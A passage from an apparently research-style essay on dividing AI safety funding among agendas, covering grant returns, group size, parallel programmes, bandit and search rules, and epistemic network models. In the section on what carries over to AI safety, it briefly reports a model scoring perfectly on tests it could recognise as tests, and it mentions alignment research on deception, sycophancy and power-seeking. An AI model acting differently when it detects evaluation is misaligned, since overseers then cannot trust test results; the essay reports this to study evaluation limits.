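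One study in the review came closer to an experiment. After the 2008 financial crisis, stimulus money allowed the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute to fund 165 projects that missed its usual cutoff. These grants were smaller than the institute's ordinary ones but had about the same citation impact per dollar. The institute could therefore fund more people without an obvious loss of quality, at least over that range.

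Supporters of concentration reply that a few scientists produce a very large share of important work. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* summarises their case, which includes evidence that past performance predicts future performance and that some research needs expensive shared facilities. This is a good reason to choose grantees carefully, but it does not show that someone already well funded would make better use of the next dollar than a promising person without funding.

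Two recent studies examined whether winning a grant at all makes researchers more productive. *Human capital, gender, institutional environment and research funding* found that psychologists in Germany published 44 percent more after a grant than their earlier records would predict. But *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found no significant difference in publications or citations between successful and unsuccessful British applicants. The British winners did later attract much more research money, so a large grant can result partly from an earlier grant rather than from better work.

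The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) thought the evidence of diminishing returns was strong enough to justify a change of policy. In June 2026, NIH's *Request for Information* (2026) proposed a cap of two, three or four on the number of its main research grants that a researcher could lead at once. A cap of three would free about $2 billion for some 3,000 more grants. NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026) counted nearly 3,300 responses, of which 40 percent opposed a cap and 27 percent supported it. NIH did not announce a decision with those results.

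In *Should We Limit the Number of Grants Per Researcher?*, the Good Science Project objected that the studies behind the proposed cap show correlation, not causation, and count papers and citations when the aim is to cure disease. It suggested that NIH randomly assign grant proposals to two tracks, one of which would favour people with few or no grants. NIH had announced a similar cap in 2017 and abandoned it within about a month, after protests from leading researchers and universities.

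Even if NIH is right, its argument is for spreading money among people, who could all be working on the same agenda. Aagaard and colleagues deliberately excluded studies of how funders divide money between disciplines, which would have been closer to the choice AI safety faces.

Mild diminishing returns would also do little to justify an even split between agendas. Under the square-root curve considered earlier, which is a power function with b at 0.5, 86 of the 100 researchers should work on A. For other values of b below 1, the best ratio of people on A to people on B is

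(0.5 ÷ 0.2)^(1/(1 − b)).

The planner should put about 82 of the 100 researchers on A if b were 0.40, and about 98 if b were 0.76, the estimate for citations in animal biology. So even when returns diminish, it can make sense for a funder to put nearly everyone on the better agenda.

### Larger groups

Critical mass should be easier to detect in groups than in individual grants. In *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, Kenna and Berche (2010) analysed the UK's 2008 national research assessment, in which experts rated the work of university groups in each subject. Quality per person rose with group size up to a point, then usually levelled off or rose more slowly.

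They attribute this to researchers improving one another's work. A group of N people contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so each new member of a small group adds more links than the last. But a person can work closely with only so many colleagues, and beyond an upper threshold the group splits into smaller ones.

Kenna and Berche also defined a lower threshold, the critical mass, which is half the upper one. A recruit adds more to the subject as a whole in a large group than in one below the critical mass, and more still in a medium-sized group, between the two thresholds. A funder with new posts should therefore give them to medium-sized groups. The table gives some of their estimates and one from a follow-up, *Statistics of statisticians* (2011).

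| Subject | Critical mass | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 2 or fewer | 4 or fewer |
| Applied mathematics | 6 | 12 to 13 |
| Statistics and operational research | 9 | 18 |
| Physics | 13 | 25 |
| Medical sciences | 20 | 41 |

For computer science, the subject closest to most technical AI safety research, critical masses of 6, 16 and 25 fitted the data about equally well. Kenna and Berche took this to mean that computer science combines several kinds of work. If so, a theoretical agenda such as agent foundations may need far fewer people than one that runs experiments on large models.

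These thresholds are weaker evidence for critical mass than their name suggests. The data contain no jump at the lower threshold, which Kenna and Berche calculated from the upper one. Groups below it did lower-rated work per person, but they still achieved something. This penalty for being small is much less severe than the step function, in which unfinished work is worthless.

Reputation could also explain part of the pattern. A department with a good reputation attracts money and recruits, so high quality may make a department large. Kenna and Berche accepted that this happens but thought it secondary, because if it were the main cause, quality would keep rising with size until it reached the maximum score. Their argument is not decisive, since a strong department may stop growing when its university runs out of posts. The expert assessors may also have rated large, famous departments more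 highly than their work deserved.

Studies that use citations instead of expert ratings have found less evidence of a critical mass. A later paper on the same model, *Academic research groups* (2015), acknowledges that multiple analyses of citation counts found none. According to *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants*, earlier work points to a threshold of about five to eight people but gives no conclusive evidence that larger groups are more efficient.

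If a viable group needs between 6 and 25 people, McAleese's 600 technical AI safety researchers could fill at least 24 groups. Timaeus, with about 20 people, is already within that range. But a university department can be healthy for decades without solving any particular problem, so the number of people an agenda needs to succeed could be much higher.

### Larger teams

In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Wu, Wang and Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They concluded that small teams tend to open new directions while large teams develop existing ones. In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, Evans therefore advised funders to support many small and largely disconnected efforts, as a venture capitalist would.

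Their measure, the disruption index, depends on what later papers cite. If a paper makes earlier work obsolete, people should cite it without citing the work it built on. The index is

(F − B) ÷ (F + B + R),

where F is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, B the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and R the number that cite only its references. A paper with F = 6, B = 2 and R = 12 scores 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2. The highest possible score is 1 and the lowest is −1.

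The more references a paper has, the more chances a later paper has to cite one of them. This tends to raise B, which lowers the score, and R, which moves it towards zero. Large teams cite more references than small ones. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, tested the effect of this difference on 47 million papers. When they randomly deleted references until teams of every size had similar numbers of them, the pattern reversed, and larger teams scored higher.

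Huang and Xie then proposed an index that compares a paper with each of its references separately and averages the results. The average score rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They checked the new index against six lists of recognised breakthroughs, including Nobel Prize papers. It ranked a breakthrough above an ordinary paper 94 to 98 percent of the time, while the old index did so 26 to 79 percent of the time.

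This test probably makes the new index look better than it is. A paper with far more citations than its references usually scores high on the index, and prize-winning papers are heavily cited. Large teams also tend to get more citations, so the index may partly measure fame. Huang and Xie do not claim that adding authors makes a paper more disruptive, and they studied only papers, not patents or software. Their critique of the old index is more convincing than their claim that large teams are better. They also cite earlier work in which the small-team advantage largely disappeared after adjusting for reference and citation counts.

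A funder should therefore not split a team merely to make its work more original. NIH justified its proposed cap partly by claiming that small teams are more innovative, and that part of its case is now weak. The evidence on grant size does not depend on that claim.

### Paying for several routes at once

Funders sometimes pay for several solutions to one problem because trying them one at a time would take too long. The economist Richard Nelson analysed this practice in the 1961 paper *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts*. Early estimates of what a design will cost or achieve are often badly wrong, but a little development work can improve them before most of the money is spent. A developer can therefore start several designs, compare them after the estimates have improved, and finish only the best.

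Suppose each of several designs would cost 100 on average to finish, with a standard deviation of 20, and a prototype costing 5 reveals a design's actual cost. A developer who prototypes and finishes one design spends 105 on average. With three prototypes, the cheapest design costs about 83 to finish, so the total is 98. A fourth prototype raises the total to 99 because it costs more than it saves on average. If each prototype cost 15, the developer would do best to choose one design at the start. Parallel work is worthwhile when early tests are cheap and informative and the designs differ a lot. It is even more useful when delay is harmful, because the developer does not have to start again after a failure.

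The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, is the best-known case. In May 1942 its scientific leaders could not tell which of five routes would produce enough material for a bomb, so they recommended pursuing all five. Three were ways of separating the useful form of uranium, and two were kinds of reactor for making plutonium. The project added a sixth route, thermal diffusion, in 1944.

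| Route | Approximate cost to the end of 1945 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | $512 million | Partly enriched uranium for the first bomb |
| Electromagnetic separation | $478 million | Finished enriching that uranium |
| Graphite reactors | $390 million | Made plutonium for the first test and the Nagasaki bomb |
| Heavy water, for a second kind of reactor | $27 million | Remained a backup |
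| Thermal diffusion | $16 million | Slightly enriched uranium for the other plants |
| Centrifuges | Small | Leaders dropped them in November 1942 |

The routes took up about three-quarters of the project's $1.9 billion. By 1945 the three working uranium plants operated in sequence, each enriching the uranium further, so none was a clear winner. The government closed the thermal diffusion plant soon after the war and most of the electromagnetic plant by the end of 1946, while gaseous diffusion continued for decades.

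The 1942 decision to drop centrifuges was not necessarily a mistake, even though they later became the standard way to enrich uranium because they use much less electricity. The leaders wanted a bomb within a few years, and the centrifuges of the time were unreliable. The best method in the long run can be a poor use of scarce engineers before a deadline.

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines, began in May 2020. Its leaders planned to back two vaccines based on each of four technologies, but ended up backing six vaccines based on three. Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech used messenger RNA, AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson used harmless viruses as carriers, and Novavax and Sanofi–GSK used proteins. The government's first large agreements for the six vaccines came to roughly $11 billion for development, manufacturing and doses. Pfizer took no federal money for development,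 but received an advance order worth $1.95 billion.

American regulators authorised the two messenger RNA vaccines in December 2020, Johnson & Johnson's in February 2021 and Novavax's in July 2022. The other two never received American authorisation, although regulators elsewhere authorised versions of both. The government kept backing the slower candidates after the first ones succeeded because it wanted more doses and a reserve against problems with safety or supply. It had also paid companies to manufacture vaccines before their trials ended, accepting that it might have to throw some away.

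The six vaccines used three technologies, but they were not fully independent, because all of them trained the immune system to recognise the same part of the virus, the spike protein. If that had been the wrong target, all six would probably have failed together. The programme protected against failures of technology and manufacturing, but did little to protect against choosing the wrong target.

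Both programmes are famous because they succeeded, so they are weak evidence of how often parallel development is worthwhile. They are better evidence of the conditions that make it practical.

### What carries over to AI safety

The argument against trying research agendas one at a time applies well to AI safety, where time may also be short, but three other conditions are harder to meet.

The bomb and vaccine programmes had ways to measure success. Engineers could measure how much enriched uranium a plant had made, and a trial with tens of thousands of volunteers could show whether a vaccine prevented disease. No test establishes that an AI system more capable than its designers will remain safe. A good result can mislead, as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored perfectly on tests that it could recognise as tests. Without a reliable test, a funder may cut the wrong agenda, or keep funding all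 of them because none has clearly failed.

A paper can be heavily cited because it is easy to build on, or because it helps companies make AI more capable, without making a catastrophe less likely. Even a perfect estimate of how citations grow with funding would therefore not show how the risk of catastrophe changes with funding. The average paper is an especially poor guide if only a few results ever reduce that risk much. The grant studies are more useful for practical questions, such as whether one senior researcher can supervise a tenth project as well as the second.

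The two programmes also had budgets large enough to fund each route past its threshold. Warp Speed's six agreements averaged about $1.8 billion, roughly what all the funders on Manifund's list together expected to give to AI safety in 2026. Vaccine companies already had scientists, factories and trial experience, so the government could buy capacity quickly. AI safety funders cannot do the same because experienced alignment researchers are scarce.

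Parallel funding is easiest to defend when it brings in people who would not otherwise work on the problem. The UK's Alignment Project may do this with mathematicians and economists.

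## Exploration as an investment in information

In the example of 100 researchers and two agendas, the planner chooses once and learns nothing afterwards. A real funder can pay for a trial of an agenda, then move people to or from it based on the results. The funder therefore faces an explore–exploit trade-off, a choice between trying options to learn about them and using the one that now looks best. The value of information is the expected gain from the better choices that a result makes possible. It can justify work on an agenda that currently looks worse than another, but only if the result could change what the funder does next.

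### When a year's trial pays

Suppose a field's current agenda yields 0.6 units of risk reduction a year. A new agenda has a 0.2 chance of yielding 1.0 a year and otherwise yields 0.3. Its expected yield is 0.44, so a funder with one year left should stay with the current agenda.

With more time, the whole field could work on the new agenda for a year and find out which kind it is. The trial lowers that year's expected value from 0.6 to 0.44, a loss of 0.16. In every later year, the field has a 0.2 chance of achieving 1.0 instead of 0.6, an average gain of 0.08. It takes two later years to make up the loss, so the trial is worthwhile only if more than three years remain, including the trial year.

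Few trials are that informative. The table shows the time needed for some others, assuming the field returns to its old agenda unless the new one passes.

| Length of trial | Chance that a good agenda passes | Chance that a poor agenda passes | Years that must remain in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 0% | More than 3 |
| 1 year | 50% | 0% | More than 5 |
| 2 years | 100% | 0% | More than 6 |
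| 1 year | 50% | 10% | More than 11 |

False passes do a lot of harm because the field then works on a poor agenda for all its remaining years. If the trial in the last row passed more than one in six poor agendas, the funder would do better to ignore a pass, so the trial would never be worth running.

The losses from these trials are also large because the whole field takes part. If a tenth of the field could learn as much in a year, the trial would lose only 0.016 under constant returns, and a good test would recover that within three months of ending. A funder should therefore look for the smallest trial that would give a clear result. The trial still needs a critical mass of researchers, since a team too small to get anything done will fail whether the agenda is good or poor.

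### Three rules for repeated choices

A funder who makes many such choices faces what mathematicians call a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. In the problem, a gambler has several machines with unknown payoffs and learns about a machine only by playing it. Before each play, they must choose between the machine that has paid best so far and one that might be better.

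**The Gittins index.** In 1974 Gittins and Jones solved the version in which later payoffs count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, each year's payoff counts 0.9 times as much as the previous year's. The solution compares each uncertain option with a safe one that pays a known amount every year. *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* (Edwards, 2019) explains that an uncertain option's index is the safe payoff at which the gambler would be indifferent between the two options. The best policy is always to play the option with the highest index and recalculate its index after each result.

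For the new agenda in the funding case, the index takes one line of algebra. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first year carries a tenth of the total weight and all later years carry the rest. If the safe payoff is λ, the funder earns 0.44 on average in the first year, and afterwards 1.0 if the agenda is good or λ if it is not. The funder is indifferent when

λ = 0.1 × 0.44 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8λ),

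which gives λ = 0.8. The new agenda is therefore as attractive as a known agenda that yields 0.8 a year, although its own average is 0.44, because the funder can keep it if it is good and drop it if it is poor.

Mathematicians have published tables for a harder case, in which each trial succeeds or fails and one trial isn't enough to reveal an option's success rate. Suppose an untried option's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so it averages 0.5. The first three values below come from *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules in Clinical Trials* (Katehakis and Derman, 1985), converted from lifetime totals to a payoff per period. The last comes from *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015).

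| Discount factor | Known success rate that is equally attractive |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | 0.87 |

The bonus for being untried shrinks as evidence comes in. With a discount factor of 0.9, one failure lowers the index from 0.70 to 0.50, so a funder with a known alternative at 0.6 would switch to it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the index is still 0.70 after one failure and falls below 0.6 only after a second. More patient funders should therefore explore more and tolerate more failures before giving up.

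Even someone who follows the best policy, the index, eventually plays one option forever, and it may not be the best one, as Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014) note in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*. If the new option's true success rate is 0.8, the funder with a discount factor of 0.9 has a 20 percent chance of abandoning it after the first trial. The funder accepts this risk because further trials would, on average, lose more than they gained.

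**Upper confidence bounds.** This second approach needs no starting probabilities. The gambler gives each option an optimistic score, which is its average payoff so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, and plays the option with the highest score. One standard bonus is

√(2 ln t ÷ n),

where t is the number of plays so far and n is the number of those plays that went to this option.

Suppose a funder has made 100 similar grants. Ninety went to agenda A, and 60 percent succeeded. Ten went to agenda B, and 50 percent succeeded. Adding each agenda's bonus to its success rate gives A a score of 0.6 + 0.32 = 0.92 and B a score of 0.5 + 0.96 = 1.46, so the next grant goes to B. (A score can exceed 1 because it is used only to rank the agendas.) Each further grant to B lowers its bonus, while A's bonus slowly rises. The funder never abandons either agenda, but funds the worse one less and less often.

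The first two approaches are closely related. Russo (2019) proved in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* that when payoffs follow a bell curve, the Gittins index approaches a kind of upper confidence bound as the discount factor approaches 1. So a very patient person should judge an option by the highest average payoff it could plausibly have.

William Thompson proposed the third approach, **Thompson sampling**, in 1933. Before each play, the gambler draws a random success rate for each option from the current beliefs about it, then plays the option with the highest draw. If agenda A is known to succeed 60 percent of the time and B is untried, with every success rate equally likely, B is chosen 40 percent of the time. That chance falls to 16 percent if B's first trial fails and rises to 64 percent if it succeeds.

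Each option thus gets a share of the plays equal to its chance of being the best. In the funding case, a funder who had to make many grants before any results arrived would give about a fifth of them to the new agenda. Learning can therefore be a reason to spread effort even under constant returns. But the rule does not depend on how much time is left. A funder following it in the last year would still give a fifth of the grants to an agenda that is worse on average, even though nobody could use the results.

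None of these rules fits a research field exactly. The Gittins index is optimal only if options stay the same while nobody is playing them, and research agendas change, as ARIA's cancelled machine learning competition illustrates. Upper confidence bounds perform well over long runs of results, but a funder who gets one ambiguous result a year will never have a long run. Clinical trials are the textbook use for bandit rules, and medicine has clearer outcomes and many more of them, but Villar and colleagues wrote in 2015 that no actual trial had used these rules. One drawback they found is that a rule that quickly sends most patients to the better-looking treatment leaves too little data on the other for a reliable comparison.

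### Disagreement about how much time is left

A discount factor can represent the risk that work ends early. Katehakis and Derman interpret a factor of 0.9 as a 10 percent chance, at each step, that the whole experiment ends. Suppose powerful AI has a one-in-three chance each year of arriving and making further safety research useless. The field then has three years left on average, and the new agenda's index equals the known agenda's yield of 0.6. If the annual chance is one in ten, the field has ten years left on average and the index is 0.8.

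People who disagree about AI timelines should therefore disagree about how much to explore, even if they agree about every agenda's prospects. In its update from the second half of 2026, Coefficient Giving says that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they did before, perhaps within the next few years. The head of its AI safety grantmaking also expects it sooner than before, partly because of rapid technical progress, the rise of AI agents that write software, and AI companies' revenue growth. This person is uncertain about these projections, though, and thinks most of the funder's work is worth doing even if transformative AI takes much longer. Some attendees surveyed at the February 2026 summit expected AGI by 2032, and others expected it later.

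A funder who is unsure how much time remains can average over the possibilities. If two years and ten years are equally likely, the one-year trial with perfect information gains 0.24 on average, because it loses 0.08 in the two-year case and gains 0.56 in the ten-year case. It loses on average only if the two-year timeline is more than 87.5 percent likely. Research might also be worth more if AI arrives soon, because less of it will exist by then. With even odds, each unit of research would have to be worth more than seven times as much in the two-year case to make the trial a mistake. But the trial that misses half of good agendas and passes a tenth of poor ones loses in both cases. The dispute about timelines matters most for trials that are slow, expensive or hard to interpret.

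This gives funders a reason to treat different timelines separately, as Coefficient Giving does with its short-timelines team. People planning for the next two or three years should mostly use what already works, and test only what can give an answer within months. Others can fund longer trials. The same reasoning favours exploring early. Edwards points out that with a fixed deadline, an option needs a different index for each amount of time left. The bonus for an untried agenda shrinks as the deadline approaches and is zero in the final period.

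### Research that pays out once

The slot machine is a poor model of research in one important respect, since a gambler can keep playing a generous machine, but a field gains nothing by solving the same problem again. When a reader of the Global Priorities Project's post on problems of unknown difficulty asked whether bandit methods could help with them, Cotton-Barratt doubted it, because such problems yield their benefit only once, or at least have diminishing returns.

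The objection counts against the yearly payoffs in the funding case, which make some sense for continuing work, such as testing each new generation of AI models, but not for a search for a lasting solution. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) analyses that kind of search. A searcher faces several closed boxes, each with a known cost of opening and known odds for the reward inside. The searcher can open as many as they like, one at a time, but keeps only the best reward.

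Weitzman gave each box a "reservation price", the sure reward that would make the searcher indifferent between taking it and opening the box. The searcher should open the box with the highest reservation price first, and stop once the best reward found is higher than the reservation price of every closed box. For a box that contains a reward R with probability p and otherwise nothing, and costs c to open, the reservation price is

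R − c/p.

Suppose one agenda costs 1 to test and has a 0.2 chance of a result worth 10, perhaps a theory that would keep even very advanced AI safe. Another costs 0.5 and has a 0.9 chance of a result worth 4, perhaps a good safeguard for the next few generations of models. After costs, the first is worth 1 on average and the second 3.1. But the first has a reservation price of 10 − 1/0.2 = 5 and the second 4 − 0.5/0.9 ≈ 3.4, so the field should start with the first.

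Starting with the long shot is better because the field will test it in either order. If the field starts with the safer agenda and gets a payoff of 4, a 0.2 chance of improving that to 10 is still worth the cost of 1. If it starts with the long shot and succeeds, it can skip the safer agenda and save its cost of 0.5. The long shot succeeds a fifth of the time, so starting with it is worth 0.1 more on average, 3.48 compared with 3.38.

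In Weitzman's example, a company compares two technologies that could cut the cost of making the same product. One is worth 55.5 on its own and the other only 19.7, yet the company should develop the less valuable one first because it has a small chance of a very large saving. Weitzman warned against confusing the order of research with the value of a project. The other technology is still worth more, in that the company would lose more without it. A high reservation price is a reason to test an agenda early, but not to give it a large share of the budget.

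*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) shows that Weitzman's reservation price is a Gittins index for a problem with a one-time reward. Cotton-Barratt was therefore right that the usual bandit model does not fit, but comparing each uncertain option with a sure one still works. Scully and Terenin also show that an index rule remains optimal when a box reveals its contents in stages and the searcher can abandon it partway, as a funder can abandon a project after a disappointing pilot.

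Long shots have no special priority when every agenda has the same prize R, because the ranking then depends only on p/c, the chance of success per unit of cost. In the original example, where agendas A and B would solve the same problem, the planner should start with the likelier one if both cost the same to test. Someone who wants to put a long shot first at equal cost has to argue that its success would be worth more.

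Weitzman's model also has no deadline, and adding one can reverse the order. The table assumes that AI may arrive during any trial. If it does, the search ends and that trial's result comes too late, but the field can still use anything it had already found.

| Chance that AI arrives during a trial | Long shot first | Safer agenda first | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.48 | 3.38 | 3.38 |
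| 10% | 2.77 | 2.88 | 2.89 |
| 25% | 1.82 | 2.24 | 2.16 |

A chance of about 5 percent per trial is enough to favor testing the safer agenda first, so the argument for testing long shots first is weakest for people who expect AI soonest, unless the test is quick. Testing both at once does well in all three cases because it wastes little money and no time, but it requires enough people for two trials.

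Weitzman's model treats the boxes as independent, but some AI safety agendas share assumptions, such as the three training methods that Dung and Mai found vulnerable to the same conditions. A careful test of one would reveal something about the others, so it could be worth doing earlier than its own index implies. The model also requires the searcher to open a box before using its contents. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, found that removing this requirement can change both the order of search and when to stop. AI developers can adopt a safety method without testing it thoroughly. This saves them the work of testing, but they may discover too late that the method is worth less than they thought.

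### Cheaper trials, unreliable judges

Every rule so far assumes that the funder can see how well a trial went. The rules fit AI safety least well on this point, because funders can see only proxies for lower risk, such as papers, test scores and expert opinions. AI agents have recently made some trials much cheaper, but only where a good proxy exists.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned teams of AI agents to reduce ten known faults in AI models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour and shared the score with the others. The best methods reduced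 all ten faults, including on a test the agents had never seen and on larger models.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid human researchers. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost $960, less than one person's eight-hour day, though this excludes the hardware on which they trained the models. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people had proposed ideas. The comparison is biased towards the agents, since the 28 researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and each winning method had the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. But trials this cheap can benefit a funder even if agents do not outperform people.

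The agents explored narrowly. Of their methods for reducing sycophancy, 98 percent trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95 percent of their methods for reducing power-seeking used one family of techniques. When Chen and colleagues required more novel proposals, the winning method did much better in a separate behavioural audit for power-seeking and worse in the one for sycophancy. All these trials compared ways of fixing a fault that was already defined and measurable, so they give a funder little help in choosing between, say, interpretability and agent foundations.

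Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on faults that appear only when an AI works for days, because each trial would take much longer. They also say their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to check. A funder who follows quick, clear results could therefore gradually come to fund whatever is easiest to measure.

Where no test exists, someone has to judge the research, and AI models are not yet good at it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models pairs of safety research proposals and asked which one experienced researchers preferred. On 92 pairs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 chose the researchers' favourite 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing.

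People did somewhat better. Baig and colleagues estimated that an experienced researcher would agree with the chosen answers 77 percent of the time. The researchers had already discussed their disagreements, and the team had kept only strongly held judgments, so agreement on ordinary proposals is probably lower. One commenter on *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The test measures whether judges agree, and experienced researchers could agree on a proposal that later fails.

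*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared over 90,000 research proposals by six language models with papers that people published in 2026. In blind reviews, experts rated the AI proposals lower, especially on their chance of success. They gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared, which suggests that the models were not finding good directions that people had missed. However, experts may undervalue unfamiliar ideas, and the power-seeking result shows that an unusual method can win when there is a test to compare methods.

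The funding case shows how much accuracy matters. Suppose a year's trial ends with a judge who is right 77 percent of the time about both good and poor agendas. Because most agendas are poor, more than half of those that pass are poor, and the trial gains the field only 0.0064 a year. At that rate, the gains would take more than 26 years to make up for the trial if the whole field took part, or three and a half years if a tenth of the field could do it. If the judge is right only 60 percent of the time, the funder should ignore the verdict, and even a trial that used no resources would be worthless. *TASTE* does not measure this kind of accuracy, but its scores suggest that an accurate judge may be hard to find.

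A funder can use some of the savings from cheaper trials to judge agendas more accurately. If an agenda had to pass two independent tests, each right 77 percent of the time, the gain would rise from 0.0064 to about 0.035 a year. Chen and colleagues found something similar on a small scale. When their agents tried to improve a single test score, the result did not carry over to other tests, so the researchers had them improve three to five scores at once. For agendas that have no such tests, developing one may do more good than funding another trial that nobody can interpret.

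## How research communities settle too early

A research community can drop a good agenda even when every member responds sensibly to the evidence. Each researcher chooses what to work on, partly by watching colleagues, and has little reason to test a doubtful method if someone else might do it. Everyone learns from the test, but only the person who runs it loses time for more promising work. A funder who follows a bandit rule sees every result and can decide to keep testing an agenda that looks worse, but nobody in a research community has that power.

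### Bad luck in a well-connected group

Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, studied this problem with a model that two economists had devised. Researchers choose between an old method, which they know works 50 percent of the time, and a new one. The new method is slightly better, at 50.1 percent, but the researchers know only that its success rate is either 50.1 or 49.9 percent. Each starts with a random level of confidence that the new method is better. They then repeat three steps:

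1. Each researcher uses the method they currently think better 1,000 times.
2. Each sees their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.
3. Each revises their confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

The process ends when everyone is almost certain the new method is better, or when everyone has gone back to the old one. In the second case, learning stops because researchers can learn about the new method only by trying it.

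Suppose one researcher tries the new method and gets 480 successes. A result that bad or worse happens about one time in ten. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the new method is better by

(0.501 ÷ 0.499)^(480 − 520) ≈ 0.85.

On this evidence alone, anyone whose confidence in the new method was between 0.50 and 0.54 would switch to the old one. If all the researchers are in contact, one unlucky result can make many of them switch at once. If they form a ring and each hears only from the two people next to them, only the researcher who got the result and those two neighbors see it. The others keep testing the new method, and their results can later persuade any of the three who switched to return to it.

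Zollman found that groups with less contact were more likely to settle on the better method, but took longer. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg 2010) reports that when groups of ten reached the right answer, those in full contact did so about five times as fast as those in a ring.

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) retells the standard example, research on stomach ulcers. For decades doctors had two explanations, excess acid and bacteria. In 1954 Palmer, an American specialist, examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in it and concluded that earlier sightings were contamination. But Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Research on the bacterial explanation almost stopped until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall identified the bacterium around 1980, a discovery that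 won them the 2005 Nobel Prize in medicine.

The history may not fit the model neatly. A later search of the medical literature suggests that most researchers had lost interest in bacteria before Palmer's paper appeared. If so, the paper's wide circulation cannot have been the main cause of that loss of interest. Marshall also blamed drug companies' financial interests, which the model leaves out, for part of the delay after the discovery.

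### A narrow range of hard problems

In Zollman's model, researchers had to detect a difference of a tenth of a percentage point between two methods' success rates. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with other numbers and found that the advantage of less contact mostly disappeared. With ten researchers, a ring was less than two percentage points more reliable than a group in full contact when the new method worked 51 percent of the time, and no more reliable at 52.5 percent. Larger groups and larger batches of data also shrank the advantage. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, groups in full contact found the better method 99.12 percent of the time, in an average of 20 rounds, while rings always found it but took an average of 1,977.

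Less contact between researchers therefore helps only when a few of them, with little data, compare methods that are almost equally good. Some choices in AI safety may be like this. Many agendas have a few dozen people and few clear results, and experts cannot agree on which are better. However, Rosenstock and colleagues warn that the models are too simple for anyone to say which real communities they represent.

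They also point out that the remedy is odd, since it asks researchers to share less data exactly when good data are scarce. They suggest that a field instead demand more evidence before it drops a method, or that some researchers keep testing methods that look worse. In a related model of theirs, the ring did better when members tried the apparently worse option 5 percent of the time. Full contact did better when they tried it 35 percent of the time, which suggests that researchers can safely share everything if they explore enough.

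### Other ways to keep alternatives alive

*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many known ways to improve group decisions work by keeping several solutions in use for a time before the group agrees on one. In simulations, stubbornness, mild confirmation bias and moderate distrust between subgroups can all do this. A stubborn researcher keeps testing a method after bad results, and a distrustful one does not abandon it just because a rival reports a failure.

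Nobody would want to encourage bias or distrust for this reason, and too much of either can leave a community permanently divided. The ways of delaying agreement also work badly together. In one set of simulations, very stubborn researchers did well when everyone shared results with everyone else, because they eventually saw enough evidence to change their minds. In a ring, where each researcher shared results only with their neighbors, they often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds, and by then some had spent their whole careers on the worse method.

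Funding can sustain an alternative agenda without these drawbacks. Researchers can share all their results, and even agree on which agenda looks best, while a funder pays some of them to work on another.

### Followers and mavericks

The researchers in Zollman's model choose between two known methods, but real researchers also have to find methods worth trying. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) models this as a search across a landscape of 10,201 squares. Each square is an approach to the same topic, defined by its combination of question, instruments, analysis and background theory. The square's height is the importance of what that approach would reveal. Most of the landscape is flat and worthless, but it has two hills.

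The simulated researchers start on flat ground and see only what is near them. Lone searchers ignore one another and keep moving uphill. Followers move to a better neighbouring square that someone has already visited, if there is one. Mavericks prefer squares that nobody has visited. The table shows how much of the two hills 400 researchers of each type explored.

| Type of researcher | Rounds | Share of worthwhile approaches visited |
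|---|---|---|
| Followers | 1,000 | 17% |
| Lone searchers | 500 | 24% |
| Lone searchers | 10,000 | 69% |
| Mavericks | 200 | 90% |

Weisberg and Muldoon recommended a few mavericks among many followers rather than a community made up only of mavericks. They assumed that mavericks need more resources because they cannot borrow their neighbours' equipment and techniques. When they added ten mavericks to 400 followers, the share of worthwhile approaches explored rose from 17 to 28 percent. They attributed part of the rise to mavericks leading followers to better approaches.

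Their own figures give little support to that explanation. Ten mavericks working without followers visited 12 percent of the worthwhile approaches. If their visits overlapped with the followers' only by chance, the two groups together would cover about 27 percent, almost exactly what the mixed group covered. With 100 followers, the mixed group covered slightly less than the same calculation predicts.

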